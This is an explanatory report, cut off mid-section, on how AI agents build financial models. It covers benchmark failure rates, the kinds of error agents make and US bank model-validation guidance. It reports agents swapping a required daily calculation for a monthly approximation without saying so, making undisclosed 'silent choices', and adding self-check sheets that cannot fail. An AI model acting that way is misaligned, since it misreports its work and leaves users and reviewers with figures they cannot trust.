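# Financial models built by AI agents: validation, hidden errors and review before use

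## What is a financial model, and what does an AI agent do when it builds one?

A financial model is a set of calculations that turns data and assumptions into a figure for a financial decision, such as the value of a company, a forecast of its cash or the amount a bank might lose on its loans. People have built these models by hand for decades, mostly in spreadsheets. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a spreadsheet, a code interpreter or a database. Since early 2026, agents have been able to build financial models from a written request, often in under an hour. The resulting workbook usually looks like the work of a trained analyst, but a reader can learn very little from its appearance about whether the figure is right.

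### The parts of a model and the main kinds

The *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) from the accountancy body ICAEW defines a financial model narrowly, as a spreadsheet calculation that runs over time and produces a forecast. This excludes a risk estimate that an analyst or agent computes in a programming language such as Python. The UK government's *Principles of QA for analysis* (QA is quality assurance) uses a broader definition that covers any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, including statistical methods. This definition suits agents better because they work in code as readily as in spreadsheets.

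Every model has inputs, calculations and outputs. Some inputs are facts, such as the debt a company owes today. Others are assumptions that somebody has to judge, such as the company's growth over the next ten years. A well-made model also contains checks that show when a value is outside its expected range or when two figures that should agree do not. ICAEW advises modellers to keep inputs, calculations and outputs apart, so that a reader can find an assumption and change it. If the builder hardcodes a 20% tax rate by typing it into a formula, changing the rate on the input sheet has no effect on that formula. Poor layout can cost money even when the arithmetic is correct. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Barclays, which bought 179 more Lehman Brothers assets than it meant to in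 2008 because a spreadsheet was unclear.

Four kinds of model come up repeatedly in what follows:

- A discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation converts the cash a company should produce in future into today's money and adds it up.
- A three-statement model forecasts the income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement together, with links between them, so that a change in one carries through to the others.
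- A debt schedule tracks what a company owes, the interest on it and the repayments, often across several loans with different claims on the cash.
- A statistical risk model estimates from past data how likely or how large a loss is, for instance what share of borrowers will default.

Real assignments mix them. DayMonthYear, one of the 101 tasks that Poeltl and colleagues wrote to test agents, requires a daily three-statement model covering ten years, with statements that agree on all 3,653 days, and a monthly DCF built on top of it. The researchers estimate that a modeller with at least three years' experience would need about nine hours to complete it.

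### A valuation worked through

Suppose a firm expects cash flow of $10m next year, before it pays interest, and that cash flow then grows by 2% a year forever. The discount rate, the yearly return its investors require, is 9%. The firm has $40m of debt and, for simplicity, no spare cash.

At 9%, $10m a year from now is worth 10/1.09 = $9.17m today. The following year brings $10.2m, worth 10.2/1.09² = $8.59m, and the year after that adds $8.03m. Each amount is the previous one multiplied by 1.02/1.09. The amounts therefore shrink, and the endless series has a finite sum:

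Value of the firm = 10/1.09 + (10 × 1.02)/1.09² + (10 × 1.02²)/1.09³ + … = 10/(0.09 − 0.02) = $142.9m

The formula works only when the discount rate exceeds the growth rate. The cash flow is measured before interest, so it belongs to both lenders and shareholders, and $142.9m is the value of the whole firm. Subtracting the $40m of debt leaves $102.9m of equity, the shareholders' part.

In practice, an analyst forecasts perhaps ten years line by line and applies the formula only to later years, whose value is called the terminal value. Here the first ten years contribute $69.3m and the terminal value $73.6m, which add up to the same total as before. More than half of the firm's value depends on years that nobody has forecast in detail, and on the gap between the 9% discount rate and the 2% growth rate. At a discount rate of 8%, the firm would be worth $166.7m and the equity would be worth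 $126.7m, 23% more than at 9%.

Poeltl and colleagues observe that each step in a valuation like this is simple, but that leaving one out still gives a reasonable-looking number. For example, someone who forgot the debt would report $142.9m.

### What the agent does, step by step

Poeltl and colleagues estimated how long their tasks would take a person by dividing the job into reading the instructions, understanding the assumptions, planning the structure, building, answering the questions and debugging. An agent goes through much the same stages. At every stage it also makes decisions that the request left open, often without telling the user. The decisions it doesn't mention can be called silent choices. Many of them are good defaults, but a user cannot question a choice without knowing that the agent made it.

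**Reading the request.** In *Testing Claude Opus 4.6*, statzhero (2026) gave the newly released model a deliberately vague one-sentence request to convert Volkswagen's research and development expenses to capitalised ones, using a 677-page annual report. Claude produced a full spreadsheet with write-off schedules, adjusted metrics and returns on capital. Capitalising research spending means treating it as an asset and writing it off over several years, but the request didn't say how many. Similarly, if the request in the worked valuation had given the cash flow as "$10m" without naming the year, an agent could have read it as last year's figure, grown it to $10.2m and valued the equity at $105.7m.

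**Gathering data.** The agent opens the user's files, searches the web or queries a data provider through a connector (a link to the provider's database). Anthropic's *Update your financial model after earnings* describes a workflow in which the agent pulls a company's results and investor call transcript from S&P, compares them with the existing model and flags items that the user then takes into Excel. At this step, the agent may choose which source, period and version of a figure to use without telling the user. For example, "adjusted" profit depends on which costs somebody decided to exclude, and debt may or may not include leases.

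An agent building a financial model has to choose a method. To value a company, for example, it can discount the company's cash flows or compare the company with similar listed ones. Statistical work leaves more choices open. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on a social-science question about immigration. Claude Code put the number of immigrants and the flow of new arrivals into one regression, while Codex used separate regressions, and a researcher could defend either choice. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested the same hypotheses on the same market data, and most of their disagreement came from a handful of such choices.

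**Writing formulas or code.** This step involves many small choices. In the worked valuation, each year's cash arrives at the end of the year. If cash arrives evenly through the year, analysts often discount it from mid-year, which raises the firm's value to $149.1m and the equity value to $109.1m. Excel's NPV function, which adds up discounted cash flows, also has a built-in timing assumption. In DayMonthYear, it gives the value on 31 December 2026, but the task asks for the value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later.

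The discount rate can also cause problems. Analysts commonly set it to the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which averages the returns that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much of the firm each group finances. The weights depend on the value of the equity, which the model is meant to find, so the agent has to guess a value and repeat the calculation with each result until the guess and the result agree. If it guesses $60m, gets $80m and stops, the workbook will value the equity at $80m using a discount rate based on $60m.

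Agents nearly always add a sheet of checks to the model, and what to check against is another choice they make without telling the user. On one task, Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. The test could not fail, because an average always lies within that range. A useful sense check needs information from outside the model, such as the prices of comparable companies.

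**Reporting.** Finally, the agent writes a summary and states the final figure. On DayMonthYear, the AI model Kimi K3 replaced the required daily calculation with a monthly approximation over 120 months. A user who reads only the final figure cannot notice such a substitution unless the agent mentions it in the summary. ICAEW wants key assumptions written down inside the workbook, and gives the example of assuming that cash arrives at the end of each period, which changes the valuation above by $6m.

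### The harness, and why two runs can differ

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools and instructions, which makes it an agent. Poeltl and colleagues built a simple harness that calls the language model in a loop. On each call, the model picks from 21 spreadsheet tools for tasks such as editing cells, inspecting the structure and searching. After every formula edit, the harness recalculates the workbook and returns the results to the language model, which decides what to do next. The loop ends after at most 40 calls.

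They also tested three kinds of commercial harness: the vendors' chat products, their coding tools and their Excel add-ins. With the same AI model inside, the share of workbooks that met the full professional standard varied greatly between harnesses, while numerical accuracy stayed largely stable across the commercial ones. The choice of product seems to affect how easily a colleague can read and reuse a workbook more than whether its numbers are right. The comparison does not show which part of a harness causes the difference.

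Two runs of the same request can differ even in the same harness. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and normally draws one at random, so runs may diverge early on. Removing the random draw helps only partly, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that repeated calls may give different results even with settings meant to prevent it. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) credits the AI company Thinking Machines Lab with finding the main cause, variation in batch size. A provider processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch slightly alters the probabilities the model computes, which can change the word chosen when two are almost equally probable.

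An agent bases each step on the ones before, so a small difference in its plan can lead to a different data source or a different terminal value, whereas one changed word in a chat answer rarely matters. The product can also change between runs. Poeltl and colleagues found that the vendors' chat products and Excel add-ins show no version numbers, so they recorded the date of each attempt instead.

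Practitioners know well that agents can give different answers at different times. Ian Schnoor, who directs the Financial Modeling Institute, which examines and accredits modellers, writes in *Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI* that every agentic tool has shown this behaviour so far. Researchers seldom measure it because long runs are expensive. Poeltl and colleagues recorded one attempt per agent and task. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) also rests on a single run for each paper it re-examines, and its authors acknowledge that they do not know how much a repeat would change the outcome.

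### The products, and the jump of February 2026

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell agents that work inside Excel. Microsoft released its agent on Windows desktops in January 2026 as Agent Mode, with a choice between OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models (tmobrien, *Agent Mode in Excel is now generally available on desktop*, Microsoft Excel blog, 2026). Microsoft now calls it editing with Copilot. In June the company added "skills", written instructions for recurring jobs such as a DCF, and connectors to data providers including FactSet and Morningstar. According to Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel built for the era of frontier finance* (2026), Copilot can also ask clarifying questions and list the formulas and assumptions it plans to change before it edits anything, which lets users see some of the choices it would otherwise make without telling them.

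Anthropic first offered its Excel add-in as a research preview in *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* and has since made it generally available. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* adds ten agent templates, including a "Model builder" that works from company filings and data feeds and a "Valuation reviewer" that checks valuations against comparable companies and the firm's own standards. OpenAI followed in March with an add-in that asks permission before it changes a workbook. In September, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks, with Morgan Stanley and Evercore as design partners. *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes its built-in market data and citations that let a banker trace a figure to its source.

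These pages show what the makers offer, but it is harder to tell how much of it finance staff use. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise caution about claims of adoption, since nobody has a clear definition or a way to measure the return. The appeal is clear from the time and cost involved. In October, the top-ranked AI model on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, took about 30 minutes and $16 per modelling task.

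Schnoor dates the change to February 2026. In ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026), he calls the earlier tools "lousy" and says they could fill in a template but struggled to build a model from scratch. He and two fellow podcasters had tried many of them, and found Claude Opus 4.6 a "gamechanger". Anthropic released it on 5 February. The same day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases New Model That’s Adept at Financial Research* (2026) reported the company's statement that it could produce analyses that take a person days. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that it scored over 23 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 across about 50 finance tasks. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026) reported that GPT-5 scored 43.7% on an investment banking test and GPT-5.4 Thinking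 scored 87.3%.

Both companies evaluated their own products on their own tests. Schnoor's verdict is an expert's impression, and his institute supplies Microsoft with test cases. Still, all three accounts indicate that agents began to produce workable whole models from broad requests within the same few weeks. The best agents still got many of the harder tasks wrong that autumn.

### What "unreviewed" means

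A financial model is unreviewed if nobody other than its builder has tested it before someone uses it. The agent's own checks do not count as review. Anthropic's templates include subagents, which are further AI models that the main agent calls on for jobs such as checking methodology. Their checks do not count either, because the subagents are part of the builder. A user who reads the summary and finds the figure plausible has not tested the model.

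A reviewer can start with a simple test suggested by ICAEW, which is to predict how the results should respond to a change in the inputs, make the change and compare the results with the prediction. In the worked valuation, raising the debt from $40m to $50m should lower the equity by exactly $10m and leave the value of the firm unchanged. Where a model's impact is particularly significant, ICAEW recommends peer review by a colleague, or even a professional audit.

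Anthropic says users review and approve the agent's work before it reaches a client or anyone acts on it. This is the intended use, but you can't tell from a finished workbook whether anyone did this. Schnoor's checklist for modellers therefore includes checking whether the file has a change log and whether an AI-built model comes with a record of the prompts and specifications used to build it. With that record, a reviewer can at least separate what the user asked for from what the agent decided.

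## How often are agent-built models wrong, and in what ways?

The best agents now usually get every figure right on easy tasks, but on harder ones even the best agent gets at least one figure wrong in about half of its workbooks. The most detailed evidence comes from MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks that Poeltl and colleagues published in October 2026. They tested 20 agents, which combined eight AI models with four kinds of harness. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, came first and passed 16% of the tasks. Many of the weaker agents passed none.

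Passing requires more than correct figures. When graded only on its figures, the best agent solved 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder and 45% of those rated hard.

### What an agent has to do to pass

Finance experts wrote every task for the test. Each starts with a workbook that contains instructions, assumptions, any data the model needs and a list of questions. The agent builds the model in that workbook and answers the questions with formulas. The tasks cover 16 kinds of work, from DCF valuations and debt schedules to personal finance calculators. About half are medium-hard or hard, and the researchers estimate that the longest would take an experienced modeller 33 hours.

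Every agent also receives "house standards", a short document in the style of a firm's internal guidelines. It specifies conventions that vary between firms, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers, so that no agent loses marks for guessing them wrong.

The researchers grade each workbook on up to 126 of their 129 criteria, depending on the task. Final calculation accuracy carries the most weight. An agent fails this criterion if even one answer is wrong or missing. It also fails if it types in an answer as a number, even a correct one, because a reader cannot tell where the number came from. Differences in rounding and display don't count as errors, but reporting thousands when the task asks for millions does.

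The 59% therefore counts workbooks in which every answer was right, and the share of individual answers that were right is probably much higher. DayMonthYear, the ten-year daily model described earlier, comes with 130 questions. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all 130 right only 27% of the time (0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27). In a real model the chances are not independent, since a mistake in an early step spoils the answers that build on it. Requiring every answer to be right is strict, but it suits valuations, where one wrong link can change the final figure.

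The other 128 criteria mostly cover whether someone other than its builder can use the workbook. For example, formulas should contain no hardcoded assumptions, and costs should have the same sign throughout. The model should still work if a user halves the revenue or moves the valuation date by twelve months. Finance experts sorted the criteria into four levels of importance. A workbook passes if its final calculations are accurate and it breaks no more than one of the other criteria at the top level, two at the second, three at the third and two at the lowest.

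These allowances partly make up for mistakes by the AI system that grades 109 of the criteria. The researchers calculate that a flawless workbook would pass about 95% of the time. The grader misses faults more often than it reports faults that aren't there, so the researchers treat the pass rate as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

MBABench-2.0 also scores each workbook out of 100, but these scores can make the work look closer to finished than it is. An agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would score around 50. Claude Code, running Fable 5.1, averaged 90.1 at its highest level of reasoning effort and 86.9 at its lowest, yet no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks.

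Accuracy and quality need separate grades because a workbook can have one without the other. A correct figure can come from a faulty formula. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the test, describes a task that required a company's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) for the last twelve months. Claude added up a window of quarters that was off by one. The quarters were so alike that the answer was still right, and a grader that compared only the answers would have missed the error. The same formula could give a wrong figure if the quarters differed more.

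That first version took its tasks from modelling competitions and a training course. The best agents ran Claude Fable 5, followed closely by those running GPT-5.6 Sol. Yen and colleagues found that agents did much worse once a task needed more than a few linked calculations.

### Why the figures are wrong

Poeltl and colleagues went through every workbook that failed on final calculation accuracy and sorted the failures by cause.

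| Cause | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month; used simple interest where the task asked for compound |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaid debt only from cash while a committed credit line stood unused |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Left every answer cell blank; produced formulas that show #NAME? errors |
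| Building errors | 11% | Included 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46; recorded a payroll tax payment as money coming in |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the market about 50 times too large |

Delivery failures, such as a workbook full of blank answer cells, are easy to spot. Misreadings and misjudgements, which together account for 72% of the failures, usually leave a complete workbook with working formulas. For example, if an agent models a $6,000 monthly salary as paid twice a month, payroll doubles and the higher cost flows through all three statements, but the balance sheet still balances.

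An agent shows poor judgement when it fails to do something a trained modeller would do by default. In one task, an agent compared a company's gross profit with its budget but included other operating income only in the actual figure. Suppose the company made $50m of gross profit and $5m of other operating income, against a budgeted gross profit of $52m. The model would show the company $3m ahead of budget when it was $2m behind.

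The 2% for missing sense checks understates how useful such checks are, because it covers only the failures that the researchers blamed mainly on a missing check. A comparison with last year's payroll, for example, could also have exposed the doubled salaries.

The causes of failure vary with the strength of the agent. Among the 12 agents running Claude and GPT models, misreading or poor judgement caused 85% of failures, and building and delivery problems caused 13%. Among the eight agents running Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares were 52% and 47%. The Claude and GPT agents, the stronger group, made far fewer building and delivery errors but no fewer misreadings or misjudgements. Misreading and poor judgement explain almost every failure by the strongest agents.

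A likely reason is the feedback agents get while they work. When a formula breaks, the spreadsheet shows an error and the agent can fix it, but no error appears when the agent answers a different question from the one in the request. If this is right, better AI models will keep removing the errors that a user can see at a glance. The remaining errors will be ones that a reviewer can find only by going back to the request or by knowing the business.

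Stronger agents also seem better at recognising a hard task. Among the six agents the researchers timed, those whose working time rose least on harder tasks were the least accurate.

### A ten-year model, one day at a time

The starting workbook in DayMonthYear contains only inputs, so the agent has to design the rest and keep it consistent over thousands of days. Each requirement is simple, but almost every agent got the task wrong. Only Anthropic's Claude Cowork, running Fable 5.1, answered all 130 questions correctly.

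An agent can get monthly costs wrong by ignoring the different lengths of the months. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in a 28-day February. An agent that divides the yearly $36,500 by twelve gets $3,041.67 for every month. The yearly total is still right, so a check of yearly totals won't find the error, but the monthly cash flows used in the valuation are wrong.

Agents can also miscalculate costs that fall only on weekdays. The task gives some costs as a daily average, although the company incurs them only from Monday to Friday. An average of $100 a day comes to $700 a week, so the model has to charge $140 on each weekday. An agent that charges $100 on each weekday books only $500 a week. Over the 3,653 days of the forecast, this understates the cost by about $104,000, or 29%.

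Errors like these carry forward because each day's closing cash is the next day's opening cash. A $100 expense missing from the cash flow statement leaves cash $100 too high on every later day. OpenAI's Excel add-in, running its Sol model, built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, and its cash figure was wrong by about 47 million. It also mishandled the repeated calculation that makes the discount rate and the company's value agree.

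Seven agents misread a question. It asked for the change in share capital and paid-in capital shown in the cash flow statement, 26.4 million, but they reported the balance, 933.6 million.

Claude Cowork's workbook also failed the task, although its answers were perfect. The agent had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and the model broke when key inputs changed substantially. Both faults are at the top level of importance, and the pass rule allows only one fault at that level. Of the 14 agents that ran outside the researchers' own harness, 11 hard-coded the timeline this way. Anyone who wanted to start such a forecast a year later would have to edit the workbook by hand and could introduce errors.

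On harder tasks, agents also tend to write long formulas with many nested functions. When a figure looks odd, a reviewer struggles to find the step that caused it.

### How bankers and other experts rated the agents of early 2026

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) asked investment bankers whether a finance team would use an agent's work, which an answer key cannot settle. They developed 100 tasks with 502 current and former bankers from firms including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Evercore. Many tasks require several files, such as an Excel valuation and a PowerPoint presentation that must agree. The agent gathers its own data from company filings, a market data service and a folder of documents. The same tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21 hours.

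The researchers tested nine AI models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bankers rated the agents' work on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is", and gave none of it the top rating. The researchers set a pass mark to match the bankers' two highest ratings, so a pass means the work needs light edits at most. GPT-5.4 did best, passing an average of 16% of the tasks per run over three runs. It passed 13% of them in all three, which suggests that few of its passes were luck. For most models, though, the pass rate rose considerably when only the best of three attempts counted.

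That 16% equals the best pass rate on MBABench-2.0, but the tasks, AI models and pass marks differ, so the match does not mean that agents made no progress between spring and autumn. By a stricter count, GPT-5.4 was far from replacing a junior banker, since only 2% of its results met every criterion that the bankers considered critical.

People also make mistakes in financial models, but few tests compare their work with an agent's. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for ten of its 25 tasks. Human experts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each built the same models, and finance professionals graded all of them against detailed criteria. Such comparisons are rare because they take so much time. The experts spent more than 180 hours building models for the ten tasks, and grading took over 50 hours more.

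The experts scored 77.2% on average, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%. The experts took 18.3 hours per task, while both agents took less than one hour. The graders judged that starting again would be quicker than repairing one of the ten human models, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Claude's.

GPT-5.4's average is only six points below the experts', but its results varied more. It beat the human expert on three tasks, including a forecast for the drug company Merck and a buyout model for the games publisher Electronic Arts. On a three-statement model for the technology company Rackspace, it scored 49.2% to the expert's 77.4%, while the lowest human score on any task was 67.6%. For someone relying on a single financial model, the low scores matter as well as the average.

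Krumdick and colleagues found that both agents were good at extracting information from documents but much weaker at turning it into a precise model that someone else could check. By autumn, the strongest agents on MBABench-2.0 had mostly overcome the mechanical part of that weakness, but their workbooks were still hard to check.

### Scores in autumn 2026

Vals AI runs its Excel Modeling Benchmark on new AI models as they come out, so its results are better suited to tracking change over time. The tasks are financial models from investment banking and private equity that would take an expert at least five hours to build. Each agent does every task in two ways. In one, it fills in a template, and the graders compare each cell with an expert's model. In the other, it builds the workbook from scratch and earns partial credit for its figures, formulas and presentation.

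Claude Fable 5.1 led the October table with 76.7%. That score is far above the pass rates on MBABench-2.0 because an agent gets credit for everything it does correctly, even if the final figure is wrong. When Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it scored 89% on the formula checks and 64% on the numerical ones. A formula can point to the right cells and still give a wrong result if one of those cells is wrong.

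The same effect explains which tasks go badly. Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both DCF valuations and leveraged buyouts (takeovers financed largely with debt), where each step feeds the next. It scored 87% on summaries of company data, where a mistake usually doesn't affect other figures.

On the same test, the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.7% overall and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from the template tasks, where the score rose from 60.4% to 81.4%. On workbooks built from scratch, the score for numerical checks rose only from 60% to 64%. A template settles many choices about structure and method in advance. The figures improved much less where the agent had to make those choices itself, which fits the finding that misreadings and misjudgements persist in the strongest agents. Some failed checks may also reflect defensible choices that differed from the expert's.

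Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) covers shorter questions about listed companies, and each AI model answers every question three times. An answer scores zero if it gets wrong any fact or figure that the graders treat as essential. Gemini 4 Argon led at the end of October with 65.4%. When only flawless answers counted, the best score was a little over 50%.

Financial modelling was the hardest of the nine categories. The best AI model in that category scored 34.5%, while the best in earnings analysis scored 84.8%. The modelling score is much lower than those on the Excel test partly because of the all-or-nothing rule for essential figures. The agents also had a calculator but no spreadsheet.

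Vals AI has since replaced both tests with new versions. According to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*, Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on both when it came out in November. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) lists these scores for four of that month's models as of 21 November:

| AI model | Excel Modeling Benchmark v1.1 | Finance Agent v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.4% | 69.5% |
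| Gemini 4 Neon | 76.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 76.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 74.3% | 58.9% |

The new Excel version uses a different AI grader, which barely affects the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 got 75.9% on the old version and 75.8% on the new one. The rise from 76.7% for Fable 5.1 to 77.4% for Fable 5.2 is therefore a very small improvement. Scores on the two versions of Finance Agent cannot be compared in this way, because Opus 5.5 rose from 58.6% to 67.8% with the change of version alone. Skill at one kind of task also does not guarantee skill at the other. In the table, GPT-6.2 Astra nearly matches Fable 5.2 at building workbooks but is almost nine points behind on questions about companies.

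### From test tasks to office work

MBABench-2.0 has only 20 hard tasks, and the best agent solved nine of them (45%). It attempted each one once, so luck could move its score by about ten points. The broad pattern is more reliable than any one agent's rank because it is based on about 2,000 attempts in total.

Poeltl and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks. They argue that a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work, and that a quality standard should follow from what the work requires. This is a fair defence of the standard, but the 16% is hard to interpret without a human pass rate. Agents are far behind if most trained modellers would pass, but much closer if only a third would pass on a first attempt. Experts in FrontierFinance lost nearly a quarter of the marks, which is some reason to expect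 that many human workbooks would fail too.

Tests also differ in how closely they resemble a real assignment. APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, law and consulting, is one of the simpler ones. Lau and colleagues report that its banking tasks take a person about 1.4 hours on average and that only 17% of them require the agent to produce a file. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can build a whole financial model.

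Even the larger tests leave out most of the discussion that takes place during office work. The agents on MBABench-2.0 worked from written instructions and delivered one workbook. In an office, an analyst can ask whether a question means the balance of share capital or its movement, and a manager who sees an odd payroll figure can return the model for correction. Such exchanges could prevent or correct many of the misreadings that account for 44% of the failures, so agents may perform better with an attentive user than they did on the test.

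Other differences work in the opposite direction. The researchers revised their instructions repeatedly to remove ambiguity, supplied the assumptions and told the agents which conventions to follow. Few managers do all of this. The one-sentence request about Volkswagen's research spending, described earlier, did not specify the write-off period, and there is no answer key for that choice. Vaguer requests leave more to the agent's judgement, which is where the strongest agents have improved least.

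## What does US bank guidance ask of model validation, and does it cover agents?

US bank regulators advise banks to examine a financial model's design before using it, compare its results with what later happens, and put the most effort into the models that matter most. In April 2026, they rewrote this advice and left out AI agents. The new text probably still covers many models that agents build, because it defines a model by what it does, regardless of who or what wrote it.

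### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued their first joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. Banks were using more models, partly because of changes to capital requirements. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, also traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' models had underestimated how much losses would coincide. The guiding principle in 2011 was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, adopted the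 guidance in 2017.

The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, contains the new text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, introduces the same guidance to national banks. The main differences below draw on a comparison in the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

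| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention, as the text predates them | Outside the scope |
| Size of bank | No threshold from the Federal Reserve or OCC; $1bn in assets from the FDIC | Mainly banks with over $30bn in assets |
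| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of reviewers | Detailed advice, such as linking pay to the quality of validation | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Models from vendors | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and contingency plans | Understanding and monitoring the model; no explicit call for contingency plans |
| Departing from the guidance | Formally non-binding, but with frequent references to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

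Most of these changes give banks more discretion. A bank can keep its yearly reviews or decide that a stable, minor model needs a review only when something changes.

### How much scrutiny a model needs

Under the new guidance, the effort a bank puts into checking a model should depend on the model's risk. Part of that risk is inherent in the model's assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limits. The rest depends on how the bank uses the model. *Exposure* is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output, and the bank can often measure it, for example by the size of a loan portfolio. *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

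A model's materiality depends on both exposure and purpose. Suppose a bank analyst uses the valuation from the first section, which put a firm's equity at $102.9m, to decide whether the firm deserves a closer look. A mistake would waste a few hours. If a lending team uses the same workbook to approve a $60m loan against the firm's shares, the same mistake could cost millions. The inherent risk is the same because the formulas and assumptions are the same, but the model is far more material. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. The lending team's model would need a much more thorough review.

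Even a sound model carries high risk if someone applies it to the wrong problem. The agencies therefore advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. This advice matters more now that an agent can adapt an old workbook to a new deal in minutes.

The agencies also ask banks to consider model risk in aggregate, because models that share assumptions, data or methods can all be wrong at the same time. Suppose a bank values ten firms identical to the one in the example and assumes 2% growth for all of them. If growth turns out to be 1%, each firm is worth 10/(0.09 − 0.01) = $125m, and its equity is worth $85m. The bank has then overestimated each firm's equity by 21%, for a total of $179m across the ten firms. If ten analysts had chosen growth rates separately, some would probably have guessed too high and others too low, which would have cancelled out part of the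 error. A bank that has the same agent build all ten workbooks takes on this risk if the agent tends to pick the same growth rate each time.

### What validation involves

Validation assesses whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. The people who carry it out must be capable of effective challenge, which the agencies say requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. An agent that checks its own workbook is not independent, and a junior analyst may find an error but lack the standing to delay a deal. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

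They divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To assess **conceptual soundness**, a validator examines and documents the model's design, including its main assumptions, the judgements behind it and the choice of data. This is harder when an agent doesn't disclose its choices. The validator also examines the evidence from the developer's tests. For an agent-built workbook, that includes the agent's sheet of checks, and the validator should ask whether those checks could have failed. If a model's theory is hard to examine directly, the agencies suggest comparing the model with others or using measures that help explain its results.

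**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's 5,000 borrowers, or 100, will default within a year, and 150 do. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the number would typically vary by about 10 either way (√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9), so 50 extra defaults would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But borrowers often default together in a recession, so the validator has to work out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad.

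A validator has much less outcome data for checking a company valuation. In the worked example, more than half of the value came from cash flows more than ten years away. A validator can compare next year's cash flow with the forecast of $10m, but a close match would be little evidence that the 2% growth rate is right. The agencies recognise that the right approach depends on the method and the available data. They also note that outcomes analysis helps to evaluate expert judgement in models that rely heavily on such judgement. However, a valuation relies on judgement most for the distant years, which have no outcomes yet.

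**Ongoing monitoring** is meant to detect changes that make a model less reliable. For example, a bank might start lending to a new type of customer, or interest rates might move outside the range in the model's data. The bank can then adjust the model's output by hand (an "overlay") or rebuild the model.

#### Using a model before validation

Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as when a business need is urgent. In such cases, they advise the bank to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, explain them to the people who rely on the model, and apply controls. For example, the bank might cap the size of the decisions staff can base on the model, or monitor its results more often.

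Agents could make this exception routine. In FrontierFinance, agents built each model in under an hour, but grading each one took over an hour and a half. A bank that builds models faster than its staff can review them will have a growing backlog, and each team can say its deal is urgent. The guidance doesn't limit how long a bank may use a model that is waiting for validation.

#### Models and data from vendors

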